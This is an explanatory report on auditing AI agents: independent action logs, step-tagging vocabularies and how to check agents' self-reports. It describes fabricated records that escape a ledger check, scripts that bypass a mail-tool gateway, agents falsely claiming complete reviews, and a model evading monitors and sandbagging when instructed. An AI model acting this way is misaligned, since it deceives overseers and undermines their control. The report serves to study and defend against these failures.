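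Dai and colleagues then gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to write 100 fabrications that would escape detection. The program caught all 65 that contained new text. It missed the other 35, which each reused a genuine passage from the same run, because it checked only that the text had occurred somewhere. A real "all tests pass" from early in a run could therefore reappear after a later failure. A stricter rule that lets each genuine passage count only once caught all 50 attempts in the second of two rounds, but also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness.

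In the hardest case, tested in 11 runs, a modified harness changed the output of a failed test to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The model traffic therefore contained the same false result as the record. The monitor detected the false result every time because it had logged the test program's exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate success or failure. It raised no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

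Whoever runs the ledger could still rewrite it. To check for this, the researchers obtained OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and these matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, OpenAI returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. The ledger's hash chain did not cover entry times, so the operator could have changed them without breaking the chain.

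Giving the ledger to the model readers didn't help them name faults. Their scores on the original 140 runs changed by about two percentage points or less. The researchers didn't ask them to find alterations using the ledger, but the mechanical comparison was good at finding them.

The study covers five harnesses, one operator, and coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes. Most of the altered copies had a single change, made by a script. Coding also suits this kind of ledger because nearly everything a coding agent does involves a process or a file on the monitored computer, whereas the most important effect of an agent that sends email happens on somebody else's server.

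### Where an independent record can sit

The proxy and the monitor are two of several places where someone other than the agent can record its actions. Each gives a partial view and can be bypassed.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses | How an action can bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway, between harness and model | Prompts, replies and proposed tool calls | Whether a call ran, and any result the harness never returned to the model | The harness contacts another model directly. |
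| Tool gateway, between harness and tools | Calls with their arguments, decisions and results | What a tool does internally | The agent runs a script that contacts the service itself. |
| Monitor on the agent's computer | Processes, files and network connections | Changes on other computers | The agent starts a job on a remote machine. |
| Affected service, such as a mail server | The effect, such as a delivered message and its attachment | Why it happened, and which files the agent read | The agent uses a different service. |

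If the document agent can run code as well as call a mail tool, it could write a short script that connects to the mail server and sends the summary. A tool gateway would log a request to run a script, and a policy check for calls to the mail tool would find none. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that restricting processes and their access to resources covers paths that checks on tool calls may miss.

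The firm must therefore close the other routes as well as install the recorder. Dai and colleagues did this for the GPT-5.5 runs by placing the harness in a network compartment whose only exit was the logging proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. They also gave the harness and the monitor separate database accounts. In earlier runs, the harness could access credentials that would have let it add entries under the monitor's name. None of the five harnesses did so, but an auditor would have had trouble ruling it out.

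A record kept at a separate gateway isn't independent if the team that runs the agent also administers the gateway, because that team can change both accounts to agree. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls for each deployment to name a second writer, such as a gateway or an authorization server, for every class of consequential action, and to compare the two accounts routinely. Routine comparison finds a gap like SWE-agent's before a dispute arises.

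The best place to record an agent's actions depends on what the policy covers. For a rule about who may receive documents, the mail gateway is the obvious choice, since it records each delivery whether the agent used the mail tool or a script. It only needs to store the recipient, the time, the attachment's hash and the program that connected, not another copy of the client's documents. But its records wouldn't show how cost estimates got into a summary. A model gateway could show that the cost file entered the model's input shortly before the model wrote the email. The firm would then hold a second copy of everything the agent read, which creates privacy risks.

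### What recording costs

Recording a call before it runs, rather than waiting for the result, leaves an entry even if the program crashes halfway. That entry shows only that the call was attempted, so the recorder needs to add the outcome afterwards.

Aegis, the tool-call checker from Nian and colleagues' group, adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Besides writing the entry, this includes extracting text from the arguments, a network round trip to the checker, a search for signs of risk and a decision under the firm's policies. In the test of 1,000 calls, 95 per cent took no more than 14.7 milliseconds and 99 per cent no more than 23.1. At the median, the document agent's eight calls would take an extra 66 milliseconds, and 1,000 calls about eight seconds. Aegis chains and signs its records, so this is roughly the combined delay from Level 3 protection and the checks.

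The sealing probably accounts for a tiny part of that delay. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a tool gateway, built into the core of an operating system, that adds a hash-chained entry for every decision. Each entry takes 0.73 microseconds, less than a ten-thousandth of Aegis's delay. The two systems are too different to compare closely, but a firm that finds its gateway slow should look first at the network and the policy checks.

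Wrongly blocked calls are likely to annoy people more than the delay does. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a set its developers chose, but Nian and colleagues report that it also raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). A firm that only wants evidence can avoid this by having the gateway record calls without blocking any.

The ledger also takes up storage. The one Dai and colleagues kept for the GPT-5.5 runs needed at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, and in practice took 2.78 times the space. Two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step, and the researchers saved each version.

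### What remains when the logs are missing

If a log is lost, the auditor's best hope is usually someone else's copy. The client has the email, the mail server may have the delivery record, and the model's provider may have stored the calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved their copies within 24 hours, but an auditor who arrives a month later may find that the provider has deleted its copy.

Sometimes several agents work on a text and only the finished version survives. Nian and colleagues describe a method for this situation, implicit execution tracing, which another paper from their group introduced. A language model writes by choosing tokens, which are small pieces of text, from a range of likely candidates. The method slightly shifts the odds of each choice in a pattern that depends on the agent's own secret key. The shift is too small to identify an agent from a single word, but it builds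 up over a passage.

An auditor with the keys slides a window along the text and scores each stretch against every agent's pattern. Where the best match changes, one agent's contribution probably ends and another's begins. For the cost estimates, this might show that the helper agent wrote the sentence with the figures and the main agent wrote the rest.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. The passages it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 0.81 to 0.84, where 1 is an exact match. It did better at recovering the order of the agents' passages in the finished text, with similarity scores of 0.91 to 0.95, but this may differ from the order in which the agents passed work among themselves.

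In a separate test, the researchers removed every agent identifier, and the results were much weaker. The method identified the right agent in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 4.2 per cent for the alternatives. Nian and colleagues call this non-trivial, but picking at random among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time if each contributed equally. The alternatives' near-zero scores suggest that the measure was stricter than this comparison assumes, but an attribution this uncertain shouldn't be used to assign responsibility.

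The firm also has to install the method before the run, because it works only on text that the agents produced with their keys. Nian and colleagues list deliberate attempts to remove the signal as an open problem. The method can recover only authorship, so if no surviving record names the recipient of an email, the firm can't learn from the summary's wording where the agent sent it.

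## Vocabularies for tagging a step by its function

Even an independent record that captures every action may leave out the reasons. Suppose the firm's gateway logged that the document agent opened the cost file at 16:05. The agent may have been browsing the folder, collecting figures for the summary, or checking a number in a draft it had already written. The auditor would follow up each of these differently. For example, if the agent was checking a cost figure, that figure had reached the draft some other way, and the auditor would need to find out how.

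A step tag is a label from a fixed vocabulary that identifies a step's function, such as exploring, preparing a change or checking. It adds the tagger's opinion of the step's purpose to the tool-call entry.

Tags of this kind can reveal patterns that a count of file reads and edits would miss. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the steps of coding agents into correct changes, useful exploration and ineffective steps. When agents solved the task, 30 per cent of steps were correct changes and 22 per cent were ineffective. When they didn't, the figures were 21 and 40 per cent. Exploration was only slightly less useful when the task wasn't solved, so the researchers concluded that agents often found the right information but didn't act on it.

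### Who assigns the tag

The agent can tag its own steps with little extra work, because the model can write the tag in the same reply as the tool call. The tag also exists before the action happens, and the model may have information that nobody else has about why it is making the call. But like the agent's closing summary, a self-tag isn't independent evidence.

A fixed rule, such as one that tags every file read as exploration and every edit as a change, is more predictable because it gives the same answer each time. Li, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Canonical Procedural Actions*, tried a rule like this on records from customer-service agents and compared its labels with those a language model had assigned in two separate sessions. The rule used only the names of the tools and grouped repeated lookups together. It matched all 185 labels that the model had attached to tool calls in each session,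 and produced one extra. Those 185 were only about 37 per cent of the model's labels, because the rest described messages to customers, which the rule didn't read.

An annotator, who may be a person or another model, reads the record after the run and can see what happened next. The agent's tag describes what it set out to do, while the annotator's describes what the step turned out to be for, so the two can differ without either being wrong. Suppose the document agent opens the cost file to check a number, notices a useful table and copies it into the summary. The agent would have tagged opening the file as a check, but the annotator might tag it as preparation.

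A firm should keep both tags and note where each came from. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar program for labelling agents' steps. The program stores whether a person or a model gave each answer, and a model's suggestion can never overwrite a person's decision.

### What the published vocabularies distinguish

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into six functions. The unit it classifies is one tool call or one segment of the model's text, usually a paragraph or a list item.

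| Label | What the step does |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Identifies the task's goal, facts, limits or required form of answer |
| Planning | Proposes what to do next without doing it |
| Reasoning | Works out or develops a possible solution |
| Tool Use | Makes a tool call, or directly takes in what a tool returned |
| Verification | Checks or revises an existing result |
| Finalization | Commits to an answer, or to being unable to answer |

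When a passage does two of these things, Finalization takes priority, followed by Tool Use, Verification, Reasoning, Planning and Understanding. A logged tool call is always labeled Tool Use, even if the harness refused it. Every file read therefore has the same label, so the scheme can't distinguish the possible purposes of opening the cost file. Zhou and colleagues applied the scheme to exam-style questions, where side effects matter much less than they do for an agent that sends email.

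CodeTracer's stages, which are environment verification, dependency installation, inspection and debugging, patching, and verification, suit coding agents better. The same file read can be inspection before a change or verification after it. CodeTracer also separates steps that only explore from steps that change the code or its environment, and arranges the run as a tree in which each change starts a new branch. An auditor could go from one change to the next and open the exploration in between only when it mattered. Most of the stages would not apply to the document agent, which installs no software and patches no code.

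Canonical Procedural Actions is a much more detailed codebook for retail customer service agents. It has 24 labels in eight families. It uses "mutation" to mean a change to an order or account, and "variant" to mean one version of a product, such as a blue suitcase.

| Family | Labels |
|---|---|
| Identity | request identity credential; resolve customer identity |
| Retrieval | retrieve account profile; retrieve order record; retrieve product catalog index; retrieve product variant set |
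| Working out what the customer means | resolve request referent; survey order portfolio; bind parameter from record |
| Screening and selection | screen candidate satisfaction; screen route admissibility; select variant meeting constraints; decline out-of-scope request; sequence mutation steps |
| Asking for input | elicit goal selection; solicit mutation input |
| Making changes | execute authorized mutation |
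| Informing the customer | acknowledge mutation commit; answer customer query; compute settlement amount; declare information unavailable; offer alternative courses; present variant options |
| Handover | transfer to human agent |

An annotator chooses a label by the action's immediate goal, its main output, the change it makes to the state of the task, and what had to be true beforehand, regardless of the tool or wording used. One message can have several labels, so a reply such as "Blue is available, shall I change it?" both presents options and solicits input. After choosing the label, the annotator also notes a phase, such as plan, retrieve, verify or repair, but the final sequence of actions doesn't include it.

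Two other vocabularies describe the kind of event. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format, defines seven action types: tool_call, tool_response, decision, delegation, escalation, error and lifecycle (for events such as starting and stopping). Opening the cost file is a tool_call regardless of why the agent opened it. A decision entry is a little more informative, because it must include a category such as "approve" or "classify". To protect privacy, the format stores only a hash of a tool's parameters, so an auditor couldn't tell from the entry alone which file the agent opened.

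OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes conventions for recording what software does. Its predefined operation names for generative AI include chat, create_agent, embeddings, execute_tool, generate_content, invoke_agent and text_completion. A file read is an execute_tool operation. If a product has its own name for an operation, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends documenting and using that name, so two products may log the same operation under different names.

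A program can fill in most of these event types automatically, because it sends the tool calls and receives the responses itself. The event types make a good base for a record, and a firm can attach function tags to them.

### Descriptions and hints that calls already carry

In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a developer can add hints that a tool only reads data or that it may destroy something. A fixed rule could use these hints to separate steps that only read from steps that make changes. But a hint applies to the whole tool, and a tool that runs any command can list a folder in one call and delete it in the next, so no single hint fits both. The developer may also have got the hint wrong.

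A model can also write a short description or justification of a call, which the harness shows to the user. Free text can give more detail than a tag, for example "opening the cost file to check the March total", but it is hard to count or filter. Like a self-tag, it is only the agent's own claim. A description of the whole agent is even less useful. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page gives the example "Helps with math problems", which would apply equally to every step in a run.

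### How consistently annotators apply the labels

Two annotators can agree often just because one label is very common. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

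AlphaDiana shows why agreement between labellers should be corrected for chance, as kappa does. In a study of error labels, two people agreed on 86.8 per cent of their yes-or-no judgements about 17 kinds of error, but most of the answers were "no", so much of that agreement could be expected by chance and kappa was only 0.47. When people applied the six function labels, they agreed on just 63.2 per cent of steps, but kappa was again 0.47, so they evidently found both tasks difficult.

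Zhou and colleagues had three people assign function labels to the same 120 steps. On 60 of them, the people couldn't see the label chosen by GPT-5.6-sol, the model that labelled the full set of runs. The model agreed with each person on 76.0 per cent of steps on average, and with the majority on 50 of 55 (90.9 per cent). The higher figure leaves out five steps on which the people had no majority, which were presumably among the hardest. The researchers also used this exercise to adjust their annotation instructions, so it didn't test the final version.

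On the other 60 steps, the people saw the model's suggestion and could accept or change it. The model matched the majority on only 73.2 per cent of the steps that had a majority. The two sets contained different steps, so the drop may mean little, but the people clearly weren't accepting every suggestion.

CodeTracer reports no comparable agreement figure for its five stages. The researchers labelled the runs themselves, and two of them independently labelled a random 15 per cent, but their kappa of 0.73 measures agreement on the earliest decision that led to a failure. Annotrace reports a kappa of 0.82 between two models, which agreed on 91 per cent of their 22 answers about six runs. With so few answers, one more disagreement would have lowered the agreement by about five percentage points.

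The highest agreement comes from Canonical Procedural Actions. Two separate sessions with the same model, Claude Opus 5, labelled 32 runs. They produced 499 and 491 labels, and 486 matched, meaning that both sessions attached the same label to the same event. If a is the number of matches, and p and q are the numbers of labels found in only one session, then

A = 2a ÷ (2a + p + q) = 972 ÷ (972 + 13 + 5) = 0.982

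The two sessions labelled every tool call identically and disagreed only on messages. Agreement was lowest, at 0.816, for "bind parameter from record", which means taking a value from a record instead of asking the customer for it. One label never came up in the test, and three came up only once per session, so their agreement scores are almost uninformative.

Li, Li and Cheng then replaced all 24 labels with a single one, and agreement rose to 0.986. Agreement couldn't have fallen, because merging labels can only remove disagreements about which one applies. A vocabulary that doesn't distinguish between functions can therefore score higher than a detailed one, so agreement is a poor guide to how many labels to have.

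Agreement also fell to 0.798 when both sessions had to cite the same surrounding events as evidence. Different evidence can support the same label equally well, so the lower figure isn't an error rate. But auditors who follow the references from different sessions may read different events.

Sessions can agree perfectly on a label that is too broad for an audit. Both sessions applied "solicit mutation input" to the same 72 steps, and both reported that it covered requests that looked distinct. The label applies both when the agent asks the customer for a missing value and when the agent asks for permission to go ahead. An auditor needs to tell these apart to know whether the customer agreed to a change.

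Two sessions with one model may also make the same mistakes. In both sessions, the model saw only the first 110 characters of each tool's arguments and results. The researchers had also used different runs of 16 of the 26 test tasks while developing the codebook. No person labelled the runs for comparison. Li, Li and Cheng propose having people annotate complete runs without seeing the model's labels, and testing whether the labels help anyone diagnose a failure, but they haven't yet done either.

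### When one run supplies most of the checks

Even accurate tags can mislead when added up. Zhou and colleagues looked at runs in which the model Kimi-K2.6, using the ZeroClaw harness, answered difficult exam questions incorrectly. Verification made up 26.7 per cent of the steps in these runs. A reader might mistakenly conclude from this figure that the agent usually checked its work thoroughly and still got the answer wrong.

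One run contained 211 of the 217 checking steps. When the researchers averaged the share of checking steps across runs, the result was only 3.4 per cent. The same thing happened with another model, Gemma. Tool use appeared to make up 61.0 per cent of its wrong runs, but all of it came from one run out of 75, and the average share per run was 1.3 per cent.

An auditor who wants to know whether an agent usually checks its work should count the runs that contain at least one check, and look at any extreme run separately. More checks don't necessarily mean more care. AlphaDiana's Verification label includes failed checks, so a run with 211 checks may have been stuck repeating one that never worked.

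### Rules for a usable vocabulary

A firm designing its own tags should start with the questions its auditors ask and use only as many labels as it takes to answer them. With a small vocabulary, each label comes up often enough to test. But the firm should split any label, such as "solicit mutation input", that covers steps its policies treat differently.

The vocabulary also needs a version number, which every tag should include. Li, Li and Cheng started with 98 candidate names, cut them to 19 labels and ended with 24 after four more rounds of testing. They then froze the list and applied it to 244 further runs. Those runs produced 4,058 records, including three proposals for new labels and five cases in which the model declined to choose. The researchers kept all eight for a future version. If they had changed the definitions halfway, a label might have become more common only because its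 definition had broadened.

OpenTelemetry's conventions show how quickly a vocabulary can change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the generative AI section in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new record type for retrieval and a new operation called invoke_workflow. In May 2026 the conventions were still in development. An auditor comparing logs from two different months needs to know which version of the conventions each set of logs used.

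The unit also has to be clear, because every count depends on it. The 32 runs that Li, Li and Cheng used for their test contain 251 tool calls, which their rule grouped into 186 actions. In the same runs, the agent produced 426 messages and calls after the opening greeting, and the model attached nearly 500 labels to them. A claim such as "a third of the steps were checks" means little unless the reader knows which unit is being called a step. For audits, one tool call or one passage of text is a sensible unit, because a reviewer can find either in the record.

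Some steps fit two labels, and it is reasonable either to choose one or to keep both. AlphaDiana uses a priority order to choose one, which makes counting easy but loses the other function. If an agent checks a figure and gives its final answer in the same paragraph, the step is labeled Finalization and the check isn't counted. Canonical Procedural Actions keeps both labels but doesn't record which came first within the message. A firm that wants a single tag per step should put changes at the top of its priority order, so that a command that runs a test and then deletes a file is tagged as a change rather than a check.

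Each tag should include the identifier of the event it describes, so that a reader who doubts the tag can inspect the step. A tag for a check should also identify the change that was checked. Otherwise, a reader may assume that the check covered the change recorded just before it, when it covered something else.

The record must also name the tagger and, if the tagger is a model, give the versions of the model and its instructions. Li, Li and Cheng disclose that the model configuration changed partway through labelling their 244 runs. Otherwise, a reader might have taken a change in the labels for a change in the agents. Sharif's draft has a field for the component that wrote each record, which is required if that component isn't the agent. A similar field for each tag would keep readers from mistaking a self-tag for an independent judgement.

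Function, outcome and authorisation need separate fields. Sharif's draft combines the last two in an outcome field with the values success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. "Success" means that the action had permission to proceed if the entry was written before the action, and that the action worked if the entry was written afterwards. Another field records when the entry was written, so a program can tell the two apart, but a person who searches for "success" will get both.

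The label "execute authorized mutation" has a similar problem. The fixed rule assigned it to any call to a tool that changes an order, without checking whether the customer had agreed. Li, Li and Cheng warn that the label doesn't establish that the agent followed policy, but an auditor who sees only the label could easily assume it does. In a separate draft audit architecture submitted to the IETF, an audit has to link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution, which is only possible if they are recorded separately.

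### A tagged bug fix

This run is an invented illustration. A coding agent has to fix a monthly report that leaves out sales made on the last day of the month. Under a grant called G1, it may read any file in the project, run the tests and edit report.py. The firm uses version 1 of a vocabulary with six tags:

- **plan:** states what the agent will do, without doing it
- **explore:** finds out about something the agent hasn't changed
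- **prepare:** fetches what a change needs, if an earlier step has already specified the change
- **change:** alters a file or anything else outside the agent
- **check:** examines the result of an earlier change
- **report:** tells the user what happened

A fixed rule tags file reads as "explore", test runs as "check", and edits as "change". The agent and a later annotator also tag each step.

| Event | Step | Rule | Agent | Annotator | Outcome | Authorisation |
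|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Writes that it will find the date filter, fix it and run the tests | none | plan | plan | none | not needed |
| e2 | Reads report.py | explore | explore | explore | file returned | G1 |
| e3 | Runs the tests | check | explore | explore | 1 of 12 failed | G1 |
| e4 | Edits line 40 of report.py | change | change | change | saved | G1 |
| e5 | Reads lines 30 to 60 of report.py | explore | prepare | check | lines returned | G1 |
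| e6 | Makes the same edit in invoices.py | change | change | change | saved | outside G1 |
| e7 | Runs the tests again | check | check | check | 12 of 12 passed | G1 |
| e8 | Writes that it has fixed the bug and all tests pass | none | report | report | none | not needed |

AlphaDiana's scheme would label all six tool calls Tool Use, and OpenTelemetry's would record each as execute_tool. CodeTracer would separate inspection, patching and verification, but it counts only executed commands as steps, so it would leave out e1 and e8.

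The rule gets e3 wrong because it detects a test run but can't detect that the agent hadn't changed anything yet. The agent was finding out what was broken, so the annotator agrees with the agent's tag of explore.

Step e5 is harder because all three taggers disagree. The agent had already changed report.py, which rules out explore. It asked for the lines around its last edit, which suggests that it was looking at the result. The agent's own tag, prepare, also looks plausible, because those lines include a comment that invoices.py must be kept consistent with report.py, and the agent edited invoices.py in the next step. But prepare requires an earlier step to have specified the change, and nothing before e5 mentions invoices.py. The annotator therefore chooses check and links it to the edit in e4. The agent may have planned another edit without writing it down, so the record keeps its tag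 beside the annotator's.

All three taggers agree about e6, and the edit was saved successfully, so only the authorisation field shows that G1 didn't cover it. Suppose also that the 12 tests cover only report.py, so the annotator links the test run in e7 to e4 as well. Both checks in the agent's run were then of report.py, and nobody has checked the edit to invoices.py. A reader who saw only that there were two changes and two checks could wrongly conclude that each change had been checked.

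## Checking an agent's tags against what it did

In the bug-fix run, the agent tagged its second look at report.py as "prepare", while the annotator tagged it as "check". Keeping both tags lets a reviewer see the disagreement but doesn't show which tag is right. A self-tag is the agent's own account of what it did, so how much a reviewer should trust it depends on how often models describe their actions truthfully and whether anyone can catch a false tag.

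Most of the evidence on truthfulness comes from longer accounts, such as an agent's final report or its written reasoning, so it applies only indirectly to one-word tags.

### False reports of completed work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to look for security problems in a billing service. Each set was small enough to fit into the model's input. They used a lenient test, counting a file as looked at if one line found only in that file reached the model. They compared the tool calls with the agent's final message and any report it had saved.

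| What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked at every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| It missed some files and disclosed this | 152 | 13.3% |
| It missed some files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| It missed some files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

In 80.4 per cent of the incomplete reviews, the agent misled the user, either by falsely claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the gap. Claude Opus 5 made the false claim in 59 per cent of its incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in only 9.8 per cent of its incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in 65.9 per cent, so counting only false claims would have made it look honest. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that looked at every file. The files were counted mechanically, but a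 language model judged whether each report on an incomplete review made a false claim, left out the gap or disclosed it.

Similar problems occur in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers 435 annotated reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of these, 37.24 per cent contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user objected, 69.3 per cent overstated how well the task had gone.

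In one of their cases, a user reported that some database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said that this ensured the tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded any command that began with a comment, and every command did. A "change" tag on that edit would have been accurate even though the claim that the edit had worked was false, which is another reason to record function and outcome separately.

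Agents' admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their records. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The sample is small, but an auditor could reasonably accept an agent's report of failure more readily than a report of success.

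Step tags have an advantage over final reports if the harness attaches each tag to a logged tool call, because the agent then can't tag a test that it never ran. In four of the six unsupported reports on newly built agents in *AgentSWE*, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. A list of tagged steps would have contained no run of that final code. The agent can still give a real step the wrong tag.

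A model can also help to find false reports if it has the record to compare them with. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a list of common reporting errors, along with each report and the record of the work before it. On 419 reports it achieved a macro-F1 score of 93.06 per cent. An F1 score combines the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly with the share of bad items that were found, and the macro version averages the scores for faithful and unfaithful reports. When the same model had the same records but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, it scored about 13 points lower. Both methods assume that the record is accurate, but Dai and colleagues showed that a harness's own record may not be.

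### Whether written reasoning shows what drove an action

A tag such as "prepare" is partly a claim about why the agent acted, so studies of written reasoning are also relevant. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently made the difference, so an accurate account would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

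Those models are now old, and answering an exam question is very different from making a tool call. But the result shows that written reasoning can look sensible and still leave out what changed the answer. Similarly, an agent could open the cost file because of a line in another document but tag the step as "check".

Newer models haven't clearly improved on this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's monitorability, meaning how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading its reasoning, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability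 "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The news site Forkast puts the rise in Astra's control over its reasoning at 16.1 to 60.9 per cent.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, and they don't show that Astra writes misleading reasoning without being asked. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor did. Still, an auditor who uses an agent's reasoning to confirm its tags is comparing two statements by the same model, and a model with more control over its reasoning may also have more control over its tags. OpenAI concludes that alignment audits need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

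### Training a model to confess

A developer can also train a model to report on itself truthfully. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answered, a system message asked for a second output, the confession. The model had to list the instructions its answer should have followed, assess whether the answer had followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scored the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affected the reward for the answer, so the model could admit to cheating on a task without losing reward.

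In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model marked its first sentence "(12)", although it has 11 words. In its confession, the model then reported that the letter didn't meet the requirement. The marks in the letter were in effect false self-tags, and the model's account was more accurate in the separate confession.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of responses. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all responses, including those in which the model did as it was told, so it isn't the chance that a model which has misbehaved will fail to confess. If a model misbehaved in a tenth of its responses, 4.4 per cent would mean that it failed to confess in 44 per cent of the responses in which it misbehaved. OpenAI does say that the model was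 very likely to confess when it had misbehaved, and describes the work as a proof of concept on a limited scale.

Most of the missed confessions happened because the model was confused by an ambiguous instruction or hadn't noticed its own mistake. Honesty training wouldn't correct tags that are wrong for these reasons. In the bug-fix run, the agent may sincerely have treated the final test run as a check of both edits, although the tests covered only one of the two files.

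### Recording the tag before the action

Suppose a coding agent runs the tests to check an edit, and two of them fail. If the agent tags the step afterwards, it can tag the step "explore", and the record will contain no failed check. The harness can prevent this by saving the tag and the tool call to the log before it runs the call. A gateway that the agent's team doesn't control would do this more reliably. For much the same reason, medical researchers register what a trial will measure before it starts. A tag written in advance may not cover everything the step does, but the agent or an annotator can add a second tag afterwards.

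SPADE-Bench, a benchmark cited by Smyth and colleagues, is a precedent for comparing what an agent declares with what it later does. It gives the agent simulated tools, deliberately puts it under pressure, and measures how far its tool calls depart from the plan it declared.

### The Intent Declaration Primitive

*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) turns the idea of recording first into a protocol. Tom Sato of the company MyAuberge submitted it to the IETF as an individual draft, and it is not a standard. Version 05 is dated 30 June 2026 and expires on 30 December unless a newer version replaces it.

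Under the draft, every action goes through a program called the governing enforcement component, or "enforcer". The agent has to send the enforcer a declaration with each request. These are its main fields.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| requested_action | The action, as a fixed string |
| declared_goal | The goal that the action serves, in up to 500 characters |
| reasoning_basis | One of six types, with an explanation of up to 1,000 characters |
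| confidence_level | The agent's own estimate, from 0 to 1, that the action is appropriate |
| hem_urgency | Whether a person should decide first: none, recommended or required |
| mandate_id | The credential under which the agent is acting |

The six types describe the agent's grounds for acting.

| Type | Declared grounds |
|---|---|
| RULE_BASED | A fixed rule calls for the action. |
| INFERENCE | The agent judged from the context that the action was right. |
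| INSTRUCTION | A person or a higher-ranking agent told it to act. |
| UNCERTAINTY_REDUCTION | The agent needs information before it can decide what to do. |
| MISSION_STAGE | The action moves the job to its next stage. |
| RETRY_CONTINUATION | An earlier attempt failed or met a refusal, and something has changed since. |

Only UNCERTAINTY_REDUCTION resembles a function tag, since it covers much the same steps as "explore". The others would be useful alongside a function tag. For example, if an edit tagged "change" has the basis INSTRUCTION, an auditor can ask who gave the instruction, which wouldn't apply if the basis were INFERENCE. A firm could put its own function tags in the draft's optional metadata field.

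A permitted action goes through six stages:

1. The agent sends the request and the declaration in a single call.
2. The enforcer checks that the declaration is present and well formed, and rejects the call if it isn't.
3. The enforcer signs the declaration and writes it to the log.
4. It applies the firm's policy, which can refer to the declared fields. For example, the policy might permit a payment only if the basis is INSTRUCTION.
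5. The action runs, and the enforcer logs the result.
6. The enforcer compares the requested action with the one that ran, and logs whether they match.

The declaration stays in the log even if the policy blocks the action at stage 4, so a firm that followed the draft would keep a record of blocked attempts, which harness logs can omit.

Stage 6 compares only the two action strings. If they are identical, the enforcer records a match. Otherwise it records a "commitment gap". Sato's 24 May version treated any gap as a critical finding and required the session to stop until a person had dealt with it. Version 05 requires a warning for a mismatch and adds a category for partial matches, where the two actions belong to the same family but one is more specific. The draft treats a partial match as informational in one part and as carrying a warning in another, so developers could reasonably implement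 it in different ways.

The draft has three conformance levels, which differ in how well they protect the enforcer from the agent.

| Level | Where the enforcer runs | What protects the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1, application | It can be a library inside the agent's own program. | Entries can go missing. An outside log, which the draft recommends, helps to reveal this. |
| 2, isolated | It runs as a separate process. | The agent can't access the signing key. |
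| 3, kernel | It runs in protected hardware that can prove which software it is running. | The hardware holds the key. |

In the May version, Sato required comparing the declaration with the action at Levels 2 and 3 but only recommended it at Level 1. Version 05 requires it at all three levels.

### Backdated and false declarations

Sato claims that the design makes it "structurally impossible" to fabricate intent after the event. This is largely right at Levels 2 and 3. An agent that emailed the cost estimates at 16:12 can't add a respectable reason at 17:00, because it can't sign the entry. At Level 2, the firm's administrators may still be able to add one if they control the process that holds the key.

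The claim is too strong at Level 1, where the May version allows the application to manage the signing key. Whoever controls the application could then write and sign a declaration later. An outside log would reveal this only if the application had to submit each entry promptly.

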